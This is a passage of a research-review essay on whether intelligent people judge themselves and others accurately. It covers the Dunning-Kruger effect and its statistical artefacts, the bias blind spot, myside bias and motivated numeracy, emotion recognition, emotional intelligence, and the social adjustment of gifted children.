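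Two other features of these studies exaggerate the pattern. In The Psychologist, Robert McIntosh and Sergio Della Sala argued that researchers usually use the same test score twice, once to sort people into groups and again to calculate how far they misjudged their performance. A student who scores below her usual level after sleeping badly lands in the bottom group, and the same low score makes her reasonable opinion of herself look inflated. Test scores also have limits, so a student who gets every question wrong can't underestimate his score. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) show in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* that a simple statistical model with such limits can produce the pattern without any psychological explanation.

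For this reason, repeating the original method many times doesn't help. The meta-analysis *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance* finds that the lowest quarter of performers overestimate themselves by 37 percentile points and the highest quarter underestimate themselves by 20. Its average correlation between estimated and actual performance is .32. A correlation that low, combined with some general tendency for people to overrate themselves, would produce this kind of lopsided result anyway.

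Despite the artefact, a man at the 10th percentile who thinks he is at the 55th is still badly wrong about himself, and he may choose the wrong career because of it. The criticism undermines the explanation that he is wrong because he lacks insight. It also makes the accuracy of able people less impressive. If nearly everyone thinks they are above average, the people who really are above average will be right even if they have noticed nothing about themselves.

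### Tests that avoid the artefact

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) proposed two better tests in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*. Both start by fitting a straight line to a plot of people's self-ratings against their measured intelligence.

If less intelligent people know themselves less well, their self-ratings should be more scattered around that line, some much too high for their ability and some much too low. The Glejser test checks for this by correlating intelligence with each person's distance from the line, ignoring direction. A negative correlation would support Kruger and Dunning.

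The other test is whether a curve fits better than a straight line. If people with low ability have little idea where they stand, their self-ratings should barely rise with ability, while those of able people should rise steeply. Neither regression to the mean nor a shared tendency to overrate oneself would bend the line or widen the scatter at one end.

Gignac and Zajenkowski gave 929 people from the general community a difficult version of the grid puzzles described earlier and asked them to rate their own intelligence on a 25-point scale. The scatter in self-ratings around the trend line was almost the same at every level of measured intelligence (a correlation of -.05), and the relation between self-rated and measured intelligence was essentially a straight line. They found no Dunning-Kruger effect with either test.

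The philosopher Avram Hiller objected to how Gignac and Zajenkowski had converted the 25-point scale into IQ (*Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, 2023). They counted a mark of 20 out of 25 as an estimated IQ of 135, higher than 99% of people. But someone who marked 20 probably meant something like the 80th percentile, which is an IQ of about 112. Gignac and Zajenkowski's conversion would make confident people in the upper half look much more mistaken than they were, and could hide a real effect. The worry was fair, but when Gignac and Zajenkowski analysed the data again with Hiller's conversion in *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023), they still found no effect.

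Hofer and colleagues avoided the problem by showing participants the bell curve of IQ scores and having them move a slider to their own IQ, anywhere from 55 to 145. When they analysed the data in quarters, as Kruger and Dunning had done, they found the famous pattern for general, verbal and spatial intelligence. Most of it disappeared under the better tests, neither of which showed any sign of an effect for general or spatial intelligence. Numerical intelligence showed a slight curve, but it depended on a single participant. Only the verbal results gave some support for an effect, because self-estimates were more scattered among people with lower scores (a correlation of -.17), though the evidence for a curve was shaky. Hofer and colleagues suggest that people attach more of their self-worth to being good with words, which may make a weakness there harder to admit.

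A drawback of this sample is that most participants were students and the average IQ on the tests was about 109, so the study included few of the people of low ability whom the Dunning-Kruger effect is supposed to describe. The participants' average estimate of their general IQ was also 109, so as a group they were right to think they were above average.

Adamecz and colleagues studied a much larger and more representative sample of British children and did find an effect. Ability accounted for 27.6% of the variation in self-ratings when they fitted a curve, compared with 25.0% for a straight line. Self-ratings rose with ability less than half as steeply at one standard deviation below average ability as at one standard deviation above. Adamecz and colleagues cite a nationally representative American study by Dunkel, Nedelec and van der Linden that also found a modest effect.

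These two results are a good reason not to dismiss the effect entirely. But the curve makes little difference to the predicted self-ratings of most children. In the British data, the curve and the straight line both predict a self-rating at about the 26th percentile for a child at the 10th percentile of ability. For a child two standard deviations below average, a level at or below which only about 2% of children score, the curve predicts a self-rating at roughly the 23rd percentile and the straight line predicts one at the 16th.

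The curve may also have come partly from the questions. Several offered only "yes", "no" and "I don't know", and others had three possible answers. Nobody knows whether the steps on such a scale are equal, and unequal steps can make a straight line look curved. Hiller raised the same difficulty about the American study. The able children may also have known themselves better because their teachers gave them clearer feedback, rather than because intelligence gave them more insight.

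*Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect* (Gignac, 2024) estimated how large the effect could be and how many people it affects. In two samples of about 3,500 people each, who took tests of grammar and logical reasoning, the effect added at most 7 to 9 percentile points to how much people overestimated themselves. Only about 0.2% of participants showed an effect that large, and all of them had scored no better than guessing. Tests are also least reliable at such extreme scores, so even this small result is hard to interpret.

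Tests in other areas have also given mixed results. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* used the scatter test in two samples, with four ways of asking people to rate themselves, and only one of the four showed the effect in both. Together, the studies suggest that less intelligent people have slightly less insight into their intelligence, if there is any difference. The large difference that made the effect famous is mostly a statistical artifact.

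### Intelligence and metacognition

People's ratings of their own overall intelligence are a crude measure of self-knowledge. Metacognition, the monitoring and judging of one's own thinking, includes more specific judgments. For example, a student with good metacognition can finish an exam and say which answers are probably wrong.

How closely metacognition correlates with intelligence depends heavily on how researchers measure metacognition. Questionnaires are the easiest method, but Double's results suggest they are a poor guide to how well people monitor their thinking. Other researchers have people think aloud during a task, and judges score how well they plan and check their work. This takes so long that samples are usually small.

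A third method is to have people mark their own answers as right or wrong. Kruger and Dunning used it in their last study, in which 140 students attempted ten logic puzzles about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Among students who received no training, the correlation between puzzle scores and accuracy in marking was .75. Much of that correlation follows from the scoring, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that good reasoners know when they are right. If two students mark all ten of their answers as right without checking them, the one who got nine right has marked 90% correctly and the one who got one right has marked only 10% correctly. The untrained students in the bottom quarter thought they had solved about six of the ten puzzles but had solved almost none, so they were bound to mark about six answers wrongly.

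The same study included an experiment, which is better evidence. After the test, half the students spent about ten minutes on a booklet that explained how to solve such puzzles. Before reading it, the trained students from the bottom quarter thought they had solved 5.3 puzzles on average. Afterwards they estimated 1.0, and they marked their own answers almost perfectly. Regression to the mean can't explain why the same people changed their minds about a test they had already taken. However, the booklet came close to giving them the answers. The experiment shows that learning a subject helps people see their mistakes in it. Ten minutes of reading can't have raised their general intelligence, so the experiment doesn't show whether higher intelligence would have the same effect.

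Kruger and Dunning also invited the best and worst performers on the grammar test back to grade five classmates' papers, which avoids the problem of students flattering themselves. The grades that the best students gave correlated at .66 on average with the real scores, compared with .37 for the worst students. Seeing those papers also led the best students to raise their estimates of where they ranked. They had known fairly well how many questions they got right, but had assumed that everyone else found the test easy too. The worst students' estimates did not become more accurate. The experiment had only 36 participants, but it supports the original idea that judging grammar requires knowing it.

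A much larger study, *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect* by Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, points the same way. It repeated two of the original studies with about 4,000 people. It shows that the familiar pattern could come from people's prior beliefs about their ability, from weaker performers being worse at telling whether an answer is right, or from both. The data favoured a model in which weaker performers were worse at judging their own answers. This is compatible with Gignac finding so little effect on people's overall ratings, because someone may be poor at spotting his own wrong answers and still know roughly how he compares with other people from years of school reports.

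Jansen and colleagues' result concerns skill at the task being tested, and they warned against extending it to other areas. Intelligence probably helps indirectly, because intelligent people learn most subjects faster and so can recognise their own mistakes in more of them. It is much less clear whether intelligence also makes people better judges of themselves in general, including in subjects they have never studied. Zell and Krizan listed that as a question for future research in 2014. Later studies comparing people's ratings of their own intelligence with their test scores suggest that any such advantage is small.

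## Seeing one's own biases and motives

A person can judge her own abilities accurately and still be wrong about her errors, her motives and her character. A surgeon may know how her complication rate compares with her colleagues', yet believe she recommended an old friend for promotion purely on merit when the friendship influenced her. People learn about their abilities from exams, salaries and lost tennis matches. They get less feedback on their motives and character, because nobody grades their reasons for voting as they did, and friends who find them selfish usually don't tell them.

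Motives are especially hard to check because people can nearly always find a respectable motive for what they did. A committee member who turns down a rival's grant application can point to a real weakness in it, since most applications have one. He may never learn whether he would have forgiven the same weakness in a friend's application. Greater intelligence might help him suspect his own motives, but it might also help him find the weakness.

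### Intelligence and rationality

Keith Stanovich, a psychologist who studies reasoning, argues that intelligence tests miss much of what makes thinking good. He calls the missing part rationality, which means holding beliefs that fit the evidence, acting sensibly on one's goals and beliefs, and having appropriate goals. Intelligence tests measure how well people reason when they are given a problem and told what to do with it, while rationality depends more on what they do when nobody has told them there is a problem. A man may be able to work out that the extended warranty on a toaster is a bad deal, but buy it because it doesn't occur to him to do the sum.

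In experiments on logic, how much intelligence helps depends on the instructions. One example is the argument that everything people smoke is good for them, that people smoke cigarettes, and that cigarettes are therefore good for them. The conclusion is false but follows from the premises. When experimenters tell people to accept the premises and judge only whether the conclusion follows, more intelligent people do better because they find it easier to set their own beliefs aside. Without that instruction, intelligence often makes little difference. Judges give jurors a similar instruction, but most people rarely hear one in daily life.

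### The bias blind spot

The bias blind spot is the belief that one is less biased than other people. The psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross demonstrated it in 2002. They gave people short descriptions of biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances, and asked how much they and others (average Americans, classmates or fellow travellers at an airport) showed each one. People generally thought they were less biased than the others. Students who think this about their classmates can't all be right, because the members of a class can't all be less biased than the class average.

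In 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich tested whether more able people have a smaller blind spot. In the first of their two studies, nearly 500 American students read about seven biases. These included anchoring (letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it), outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out) and base-rate neglect (ignoring how common something is when judging how likely it is). For each bias, the students rated how likely they were to show it and how likely the average student at their university was.

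The researchers compared the size of each student's blind spot with four measures of what they called cognitive sophistication. One was the student's self-reported score on the SAT, an American university admissions test. Another was the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The other two were questionnaires about how much the students enjoyed thinking and how willing they were to consider evidence against their own views.

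All four measures correlated positively with the overall size of the blind spot, at about .10 to .26, so the more sophisticated students claimed slightly more immunity to bias than the others did. In the second study, the correlation with the reflection test was again about .10, but the sample was smaller and the result could have been due to chance. West and his colleagues concluded cautiously that cognitive ability does not protect against the blind spot and that, if anything, more able people have a larger one.

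The studies did not find that intelligent people are more biased, although popular retellings said they did. West and his colleagues pointed out that most of the biases psychologists have studied are less common among more able people. This also makes the blind spot harder to measure, because researchers calculate it by subtracting people's ratings of their own bias from their ratings of other people's. If Anna rates herself at 3 out of 7 and others at 5, her blind spot is 2. But if she really is less biased than most people, that score reflects accurate self-knowledge.

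West and his colleagues had anticipated this. They mostly chose biases that earlier research had found to be unrelated to ability, and they tested how biased the students actually were. The more able students did slightly better on three of the nine tasks and no better on the rest. Two of those three tasks tested outcome bias and myside bias, and students with higher SAT scores did not claim significantly more immunity to either bias than other students did. The more able students seem to have believed that they reasoned well in general, without knowing which biases this helped them with.

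The researchers think able students guessed they would do better than others because they usually do on mental tasks, and the description of a reasoning error sounded like another such task. Their guess was reasonable, but these biases happened to be exceptions.

### Testing the explanations

Not every study has found a link between ability and the blind spot. In 2015, Irene Scopelliti and her colleagues found that the blind spot was unrelated to students' verbal SAT scores and slightly smaller among those with higher mathematics scores. But Scopelliti's team asked mostly about social biases, such as favouring one's own group, while West's team asked about errors of reasoning. Both teams also relied on self-reported test scores, and people who underestimate their own biases may also overstate their scores.

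Mandel, Collins and colleagues addressed both problems in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022). They gave 653 adults in Canada and the United States a short intelligence test and asked each person about seven of 14 social biases. A second experiment, with 404 adults, covered two social biases and four reasoning errors. In both experiments, people who scored higher on the intelligence test tended to have a larger blind spot, with a correlation of .20. At that correlation, of two people chosen at random, the one with the higher score would have the larger blind spot about 56% of the time.

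People in the first experiment were also slow to apply a general finding to themselves. After rating their biases, they read that 70 to 80% of people rate themselves as better than average, and then said how an objective measure would compare with their own ratings. Most (58%) thought they had been accurate, 19% thought they had been too generous to themselves, and 22% thought they had been too harsh.

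The correlation was .20 in both experiments, but the pattern behind it differed. In the first, more intelligent participants gave themselves lower bias ratings than other participants gave themselves, but rated the average person about the same. In the second, their self-ratings were similar to other participants', but they rated the average person as more biased. Nobody knows why the pattern changed. If intelligent people had stable insight into their own reasoning, we would expect their self-ratings to reflect it both times.

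Mandel and colleagues then tested whether intelligent people have larger blind spots because they really are less biased. In the second experiment, participants did a task for each of the six biases. More intelligent people showed less anchoring, less outcome bias and less tendency to accept a bad argument because they agreed with its conclusion. They were no better on the other three tasks. But people who claimed to be unusually free of a particular bias showed just as much of it as everyone else, except for the halo effect, the tendency to think better of attractive people than they deserve. People's performance on the tasks also didn't account for the link between intelligence and the blind spot, so Mandel and colleagues rejected the explanation.

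I would not treat that rejection as final.

With these tasks, researchers can detect a bias in a group by comparing the answers of people who saw different versions of a question. But each participant saw only one version, and a single answer is weak evidence of how biased that person is. With such a rough measure, researchers could easily miss a real link between being less biased and claiming to be less biased.

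Another explanation is that people look for their own biases by searching their thoughts, where a bias usually leaves no trace, but judge other people's bias by what those people do. The committee member remembers thinking about the application's methods but not about his rivalry. Pronin and Matthew Kugler found this pattern in 2007 when they asked people how they had made their ratings. Mandel and colleagues found only a weak version of it. Their participants said they relied more on how people generally behave than on introspection, even when rating themselves, and those who relied more on introspection about themselves had only slightly larger blind spots (a correlation of .11).

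Mandel and colleagues favour the explanation that the experiments themselves produce much of the blind spot. Participants read that psychologists have found a certain bias in people, and then rate how strongly the average person shows it. The natural answer is to repeat what they have just read, which doesn't commit them to anything about themselves. In the first experiment, 74% of participants rated other people's bias above the middle of the scale, but only 50% rated their own bias above it. Their ratings of themselves also varied more than their ratings of others.

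These results fit the explanation, but they would also appear if the blind spot were real. People who truly believe that others are more biased will put others higher on the scale. Self-ratings should vary more in any case, because each participant was rating a different self but the same average person. A better test would change the descriptions, for example by leaving out the statement that most people have the bias. In Pronin, Lin and Ross's study, people also rated one of their parents, and on most biases they rated the parent no more biased than themselves. This suggests that they weren't simply claiming to be special, though loyalty to a parent could also explain these ratings.

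### Myside bias

Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence and arguments in favour of what one already believes or wants. In the 1980s, the psychologist David Perkins asked people to list arguments about public issues. More intelligent people listed more arguments, but intelligence made much less difference to how many they listed against their own position. Maggie Toplak and Stanovich later asked students to give arguments for and against several proposals, including one that students should pay the full cost of their university education. The students gave more arguments for their own side, and the size of the imbalance was unrelated to cognitive ability.

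Paul Klaczynski and his colleagues asked people to judge badly designed experiments whose conclusions either agreed or disagreed with the participants' opinions. People with higher verbal ability criticised both kinds of experiment better, but they were still harder on the ones they disagreed with, by about as much as everyone else.

Stanovich and West tested for bias in a way that participants could not easily detect. They told some American students that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and asked whether the United States should ban it. About 78% said yes. They told other students that the Ford Explorer, an American car, was just as dangerous, and asked whether Germany should ban it. This time 51% said yes. The difference was as large among the more intelligent half of the students as among the less intelligent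 half.

The students may have had other reasons for their answers. Some may have thought that Germany's traffic laws were not theirs to judge, and others may have driven in a Ford Explorer and found the statistic hard to believe. But Stanovich and West also found myside bias on 15 questions about health, religion and politics. Smokers, for example, were less likely than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. The bias was no smaller among the more able students on any of the 15 questions.

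Most of these studies tested university students, whose narrow range of ability shrinks correlations. However, this would not normally reduce a substantial correlation to zero, and several were almost exactly zero. A larger problem is that favouring one's existing beliefs is sometimes sensible. A pharmacist who reads in a study that sugar pills cure diabetes should look harder for mistakes than if the result were what she expected. Some of what was measured as bias in these experiments may be a reasonable use of what people already know.

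### Does ability make partisan reasoning worse?

Some researchers make the stronger claim that people who reason well are more partisan because they are better at defending their side. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) provide the best-known evidence in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They studied numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and a habit of thinking carefully about them. Numeracy overlaps with general intelligence but is narrower.

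Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results from an invented study. Some saw a study of whether a skin cream cured a rash, and others saw one of whether cities that banned carrying concealed handguns had more crime or less. The numbers were the same in every version, but the researchers swapped the column headings so that the correct answer in some versions was that the cream or the ban worked, and in others that it did harm.

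The table is easy to misread because it gives counts, while the correct answer depends on rates. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example in which crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while in cities without gun control it rose in 107 and fell in 21. The cities with gun control did better, since crime rose in 75% of them (223 out of 298), compared with 84% of the cities without it (107 out of 128). Gun control can look harmful at first glance because 223 is much larger than either 75 or 107.

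In Kahan's experiment, 59% of participants got the answer wrong. When the question was about a skin cream, more numerate people did better and politics made no difference. When it was about a gun ban, people did better if the correct answer suited their politics. Among people who answered seven of nine questions correctly on a numeracy test, those whose politics the data supported were 45 percentage points more likely to be right about the gun ban than those whose politics the data contradicted. Among people who answered only three correctly, the gap was 25 points.

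Kahan and colleagues think numerate people check the figures only when the obvious answer is unwelcome. A numerate opponent of gun control who sees the figures above likes the obvious answer and stops there. A numerate supporter dislikes it, looks again and notices the percentages. A less numerate supporter may dislike it just as much but be unable to find the mistake. Kahan and colleagues argue that this makes sense for the individual, because one person's opinion about guns has almost no effect on the law, but the wrong opinion could lose them friends.

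Even in this experiment, numeracy did not make anyone less accurate. When the correct answer suited their politics, highly numerate conservatives were 21 percentage points more likely to find it than less numerate conservatives, and the difference among liberals was 32 points. When the correct answer was unwelcome, the differences were 3 points among conservatives and 11 among liberals, too small to distinguish from zero. The gap between conservatives and liberals grew with numeracy because numerate people did better on welcome answers. It grew by 20 points, but that estimate was also uncertain, with a margin of error of 16 points either way.

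Other researchers have had trouble repeating the result. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that people favoured answers that suited their politics, but did not find that more numerate people did so more. In an email reproduced in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan objected that their sample differed from the original in its size and in how much participants varied in numeracy and politics. The objection is fair, because a small sample of similar people could easily miss a difference between more and less numerate people.

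In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) set out to meet it. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the American population, after checking with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable. They used the original numbers and extended the test from gun control to health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes. They published their analysis plan in advance.

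People were 9 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, so partisanship did affect their reasoning. But numeracy improved accuracy by the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the original topic, the partisan gap was 19 points among the less numerate half of participants and 2 points among the more numerate half, though that difference could be due to chance. Only the question about taxes showed the pattern Kahan found, with a larger gap among more numerate people, and that could also be due to chance.

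By then, according to Stagnaro and colleagues, one independent team had replicated the original finding in Australia, six studies had failed to replicate it and three had mixed results. A later study, *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, found no significant evidence that numeracy changed how much people's attitudes swayed their judgment, but its data were too weak to rule out an effect. Kahan's result may hold in some places or on some topics, but it is no longer good evidence that ability generally makes people more partisan.

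The replications do not show that ability makes people fairer either. In Stagnaro's experiment, more numerate people were more accurate on both sides of an issue but favoured their own side as much as less numerate people did. Klaczynski found the same among people with high verbal ability. An intelligent partisan will probably make fewer mistakes than a less intelligent one, but there is little reason to expect the remaining mistakes to be less partisan.

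### Character and the impression one makes

Researchers can check a claim about bias using a task with a correct answer. No such task exists for a person's character, so they usually compare people's descriptions of themselves with their friends' descriptions or with their behaviour in the laboratory. In a 2010 study by the psychologist Simine Vazire, 165 participants rated their own personalities, and four friends and up to four strangers rated each participant. The participants then took a series of behavioural tests, and Vazire compared the results with all the ratings.

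The best judge depended on the trait. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and self-esteem, which others can't easily see. Friends were the best judges of intelligence and creativity, which people like to think they have. Everyone, including the strangers, judged outgoing traits such as talkativeness about equally well. Vazire's explanation is that we know more about our inner lives than our friends do, but we distort what we know when a trait is flattering or embarrassing. Kindness and honesty are flattering traits, so friends may be better judges of those too, but the study's behavioural tests did not cover them.

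Knowing how one appears to others is a separate kind of self-knowledge. A man may believe that he is warm and also know that his new colleagues find him cold. Erika Carlson, Vazire and Michael Furr found in 2011 that people can tell to some extent where others' views of them differ from their own. An earlier review by David Kenny and Bella DePaulo found that people know fairly well how others see them in general, but are much worse at knowing how particular people's views of them differ from one another.

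There is very little direct evidence on whether intelligent people see themselves more accurately. Researchers would need to test people's intelligence and see whether the self-descriptions of the more intelligent agree more closely with what their friends say about them. Vazire gave her participants an intelligence test, but she used it to check who judged intelligence accurately. Intelligent people might learn more from how others react to them, or they might be better at explaining those reactions away. The research on biases gives some reason to doubt that they have a large advantage, but noticing that one has been unkind to a friend may be quite different from noticing an error in a reasoning task.

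## Understanding other people and behaving with tact

You have to see that a friend is hurt before you can notice that you have been unkind to them. Seeing that takes social understanding, the ability to tell what others feel, think and intend.

When people call someone socially intelligent, they may mean that the person reads others correctly, knows what would be tactful, or behaves tactfully. Imagine a senior surgeon who sees that a trainee is close to tears after a mistake. She knows she should wait and speak to him in private, but she tells him off in front of the patient because she is angry and nobody on the ward can stop her.

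Someone can also be tactful with very little insight into other people. A man who rarely knows what others are feeling may still never offend them, because he always thanks his host and never asks about money. Politeness, which psychologists treat as a personality trait, can sometimes make up for poor social understanding.

Psychologists have good tests of how well people read others, and weaker tests of whether those people know the best thing to do. The most useful evidence on how tactfully people behave comes from their classmates and colleagues.

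### Recognising emotions

In one test of emotion recognition, people watch 42 video clips, each less than four seconds long. In each clip, an actor expresses one of 14 emotions while speaking a sentence in an invented language, and viewers choose the emotion from a list. Viewers must distinguish anger from irritation and fear from anxiety, which makes the test harder.

In *Intelligence and Sensory Sensitivity as Predictors of Emotion Recognition Ability*, Schlegel, Witmer and Rammsayer (2017) gave 214 young adults this test and a test of reasoning about abstract figures. Scores on the two tests correlated at .26 after the researchers adjusted for differences between men and women. People who could detect smaller differences in how long two flashes of light lasted also recognised emotions better. The researchers suggest that sharp senses help people notice small changes in a face or voice,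 while intelligence helps them connect those changes to what they know about emotions and name the emotion correctly.

The correlation across many studies is slightly lower. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between emotion recognition ability and intelligence* (Schlegel, Palese and colleagues, 2020) combined 471 results from 133 samples and found an average correlation of .19. An earlier meta-analysis by Nora Murphy and Judith Hall (2011) found .22, but it had only 11 samples, mostly from the 1970s or before. At .19, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people is better at recognising emotions about 56% of the time.

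The link was about equally strong for knowledge, abstract reasoning, memory and mental speed, so it doesn't seem to come from any one part of intelligence. It was stronger when the emotion test was more reliable, and when the test showed faces, voices and bodies together instead of still pictures. Many of the studies used cruder tests, so the true correlation may be somewhat higher than .19.

### Working out what people think

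Theory of mind is the ability to understand that other people's beliefs, wishes and feelings may differ from one's own. In the best-known test for adults, *Reading the Mind in the Eyes*, people look at photographs of pairs of eyes and choose the word that describes each person's state of mind. Researchers long assumed that scores on the test had little to do with general intelligence.

However, Peterson and Miller (2012), in *The Eyes Test as a Measure of Individual Differences*, found that verbal IQ helped to predict 42 college students' scores on the test, but skill at recognising faces did not. One reason may be that the answers include words such as "aghast" and "despondent". Someone who doesn't know what "aghast" means can get a question wrong even if he would understand the same look in person.

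In pooled results from 61 studies, scores on the Eyes test also correlated with vocabulary at about .25. *The “Reading the Mind in the Eyes” Test in Autism-Spectrum Disorders* (2018), a meta-analysis of 18 studies of autistic people and comparison groups, found that scores depend on IQ, including verbal IQ.

The link between intelligence and theory of mind may disappear when the test is non-verbal. *Can only intelligent children do mind reading* used such a test with children aged 8 to 11 and found no relation between the two after allowing for other differences between the children.

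*The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence* (Navarro, Goring and Conway, 2021) cites statistical models in which general intelligence, or *g*, accounts for most of the differences between people in theory of mind. But it points out that these models treat *g* as a real ability that causes people to do well on tests. *g* could instead be a summary of their test performance, much as a cost-of-living index summarises prices without causing them to rise. In that case, a strong relation between *g* and theory of mind would not show that intelligence makes people better at understanding others.

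### Two kinds of emotional intelligence

Emotional intelligence is skill at recognising, understanding and managing one's own and other people's emotions. Psychologists measure it in two ways that give very different results.

In ability tests, people answer questions and their answers are marked. In one question, Xavier finishes a difficult task on time and under budget, and the test-taker must say what he most likely feels (pride). In another, Connie's office mate of many years, Wai-Hin, takes a new job and they lose contact. The best answer is that Connie should arrange to meet Wai-Hin but also make friends with the replacement. In questionnaires, people instead rate how much they agree with statements such as "Expressing my emotions with words is not a problem for me."

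Scores on ability tests of emotional intelligence rise modestly with general intelligence. *TIE*, an article introducing a Polish test, cites correlations of .31 to .39 with verbal intelligence. *QEPro*, which describes a test for French managers, reports correlations of .14 to .28 with abstract reasoning. Scores on emotional intelligence questionnaires have little or no relation to general intelligence. *The location of emotional intelligence measured by EQ-i* cites one study that found a correlation of .14 and another that found a negative correlation.

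This is because ability tests are a lot like IQ tests. People have to read a description, work out what follows from it and pick the right answer, usually while trying their hardest, and a large vocabulary helps. Questionnaires ask how people usually feel and behave, so the answers depend heavily on personality and self-confidence. A cheerful, outgoing salesman may sincerely report that he understands people, whether or not he does. In the *QEPro* study, ability scores had almost no correlation with questionnaire scores (-.07 to .06), even though both are supposed to measure emotional intelligence.

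The same people can score above average on one measure and below average on the other. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents* (Tourreix, Besançon and Gonthier, 2023) describes a study of 83 intellectually gifted adolescents and 125 others. The average gifted adolescent scored higher than about 65% of the others on the ability test, but higher than only about 28% of them on the questionnaire. The gifted adolescents may have been too modest on the questionnaire, or they may have been better at answering questions about emotions than at dealing with emotions in their own lives.

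Ability tests also have a problem, because it is hard to decide which answers are right. *Putting ‘Emotional Intelligences’ in Their Place* notes that researchers still dispute whether a question about emotion can have an objectively correct answer. The most widely used test has often relied on majority opinion. If 80% of a comparison group say that a face shows no anger, anyone who gives the same answer gets 0.80 of a mark. A perceptive person who spots slight anger that most people miss would lose marks.

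### Knowing what would be tactful

*Emotional Intelligence and Emotional Hypersensitivity in Gifted Individuals* (Gillioz, Nicolet-dit-Félix and Fiori, 2023) compared 304 members of Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2% on an intelligence test, with 157 people recruited online, allowing for age and gender. The Mensa members were better at recognising emotions from video clips and at questions like the one about Xavier. But they were no better at questions like the one about Connie, which ask what a person should do.

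This is some evidence that high intelligence helps people understand a situation more than it helps them decide how to respond. However, the Mensa members also reported more attention deficit hyperactivity disorder than usual, which the researchers suggest might make emotions harder to manage. The scoring method may also have lowered their scores, because experts decided which responses were best, and a sensible but unusual answer would have earned less.

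People who join Mensa are also not typical of intelligent people. They have chosen to take an IQ test and join a club for people who did well on it, and some may have joined because they found it hard to make friends elsewhere. The surgeon who humiliated her trainee might have got every question right, because a perfect score would show only that someone knows what Connie should do, not that they would do it themselves.

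### Personal intelligence

Personal intelligence is the ability to understand personality, including your own and other people's traits, goals and plans. Someone with a lot of it might guess that a colleague who arrives early for everything would hate a holiday with no itinerary. She might also know that she herself agrees to too many projects when in a good mood.

*When people estimate their personal intelligence who is overconfident?* (Mayer, Panter and Caruso, 2020) used three existing data sets in which people had estimated their personal intelligence and taken a test of it. Those who overestimated themselves were more sociable and more positive in outlook. Those who judged themselves most accurately had higher verbal and personal intelligence, and were more conscientious and more open to new ideas.

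A sociable person could become overconfident if people are usually pleased to see him, because he may conclude that he understands them when they just enjoy his company. The result for people who read others accurately is harder to interpret. As in the Dunning-Kruger studies, able people's self-ratings may look accurate only because most people rate themselves highly.

### Are gifted children socially awkward?

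Many people believe that exceptional intelligence comes with social or emotional difficulties, and films and television comedies often portray geniuses as rude or lonely. If such difficulties were typical, gifted children should have trouble getting on with their classmates.

On average, gifted children get along with others at least as well as their peers do. Tourreix and colleagues reviewed 240 articles on gifted children and adolescents, a group researchers often define by an IQ of at least 130. Pupils who were asked whom they liked most named gifted classmates at least as often as others. Classmates also described gifted adolescents as less aggressive and more cooperative. Parents and teachers mostly thought that gifted children behaved at least as well as other children. These reports come closer to measuring tact than any written test does, since a child who keeps saying hurtful things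 is unlikely to stay popular.

Partly in line with the stereotype, classmates tended to see gifted adolescents as either very funny or not funny at all, and other pupils as somewhere in between. A joke that depends on an obscure reference, for example, may amuse only the few classmates who understand it.

Some gifted children also try to fit in by playing down their ability, copying their classmates or claiming not to care about popularity. Some of them may therefore be popular because they have learned when to hide their ability. Hiding it is common in the United States but not in South Korea, where people value showing it.

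A weakness of this research is that many samples come from special classes and summer camps for gifted pupils, which may attract or select the children who get on best with others. The evidence is also much less clear for children with extremely high IQs. According to an old idea called "socially optimal intelligence", intelligence helps a child socially only up to a point, beyond which the child has too little in common with classmates. Some studies support this and others don't. In one study, most highly gifted pupils were as well adjusted as moderately gifted ones, but the share who struggled to make friends may have been slightly larger than among other children.

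In *High Cognitive Ability and Mental Health*, Lavrijsen and Verschueren (2023) recruited every pupil in the seventh-grade classes they studied, 3,409 children in Flanders, instead of recruiting through special programmes. Pupils who scored above 120 on an IQ test reported no more worry or emotional problems than those of average ability, and slightly fewer conduct problems. But the 82 children identified as gifted before the study reported more worry and emotional problems than the other pupils, and their parents reported more conduct problems than other parents did.

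In Flanders, schools don't routinely test children's intelligence. A psychologist often tests a child because something is already wrong, and then finds that the child is gifted. A teacher who knows which children are labelled gifted, but hasn't noticed the equally bright, contented children in the same class, could easily conclude that giftedness causes trouble. The label itself might also cause some of the trouble by making children feel different or afraid of disappointing people. Lavrijsen and Verschueren couldn't tell these explanations apart in their study, and they measured mental health and behaviour, not tact. But the same kind of selection could help explain the stereotype of the tactless genius.

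The stereotype also persists partly because many intelligent people fit it. At a correlation of .19, about 35% of people with an IQ of 130 are worse than average at recognising emotions. Nearly everyone who has worked at a university has met a few of them, and they are easier to remember than brilliant colleagues who were pleasant.

### Can a leader be too intelligent?

*Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) is the best-known evidence that very high intelligence can be a social disadvantage. They studied 379 middle managers, mostly from seven multinational companies, and had intelligence scores for 171 of them, whose IQs averaged about 111. About eight people, mostly subordinates but also colleagues and a boss, rated each manager anonymously. The companies supplied the raters' names so that the managers couldn't pick their friends.

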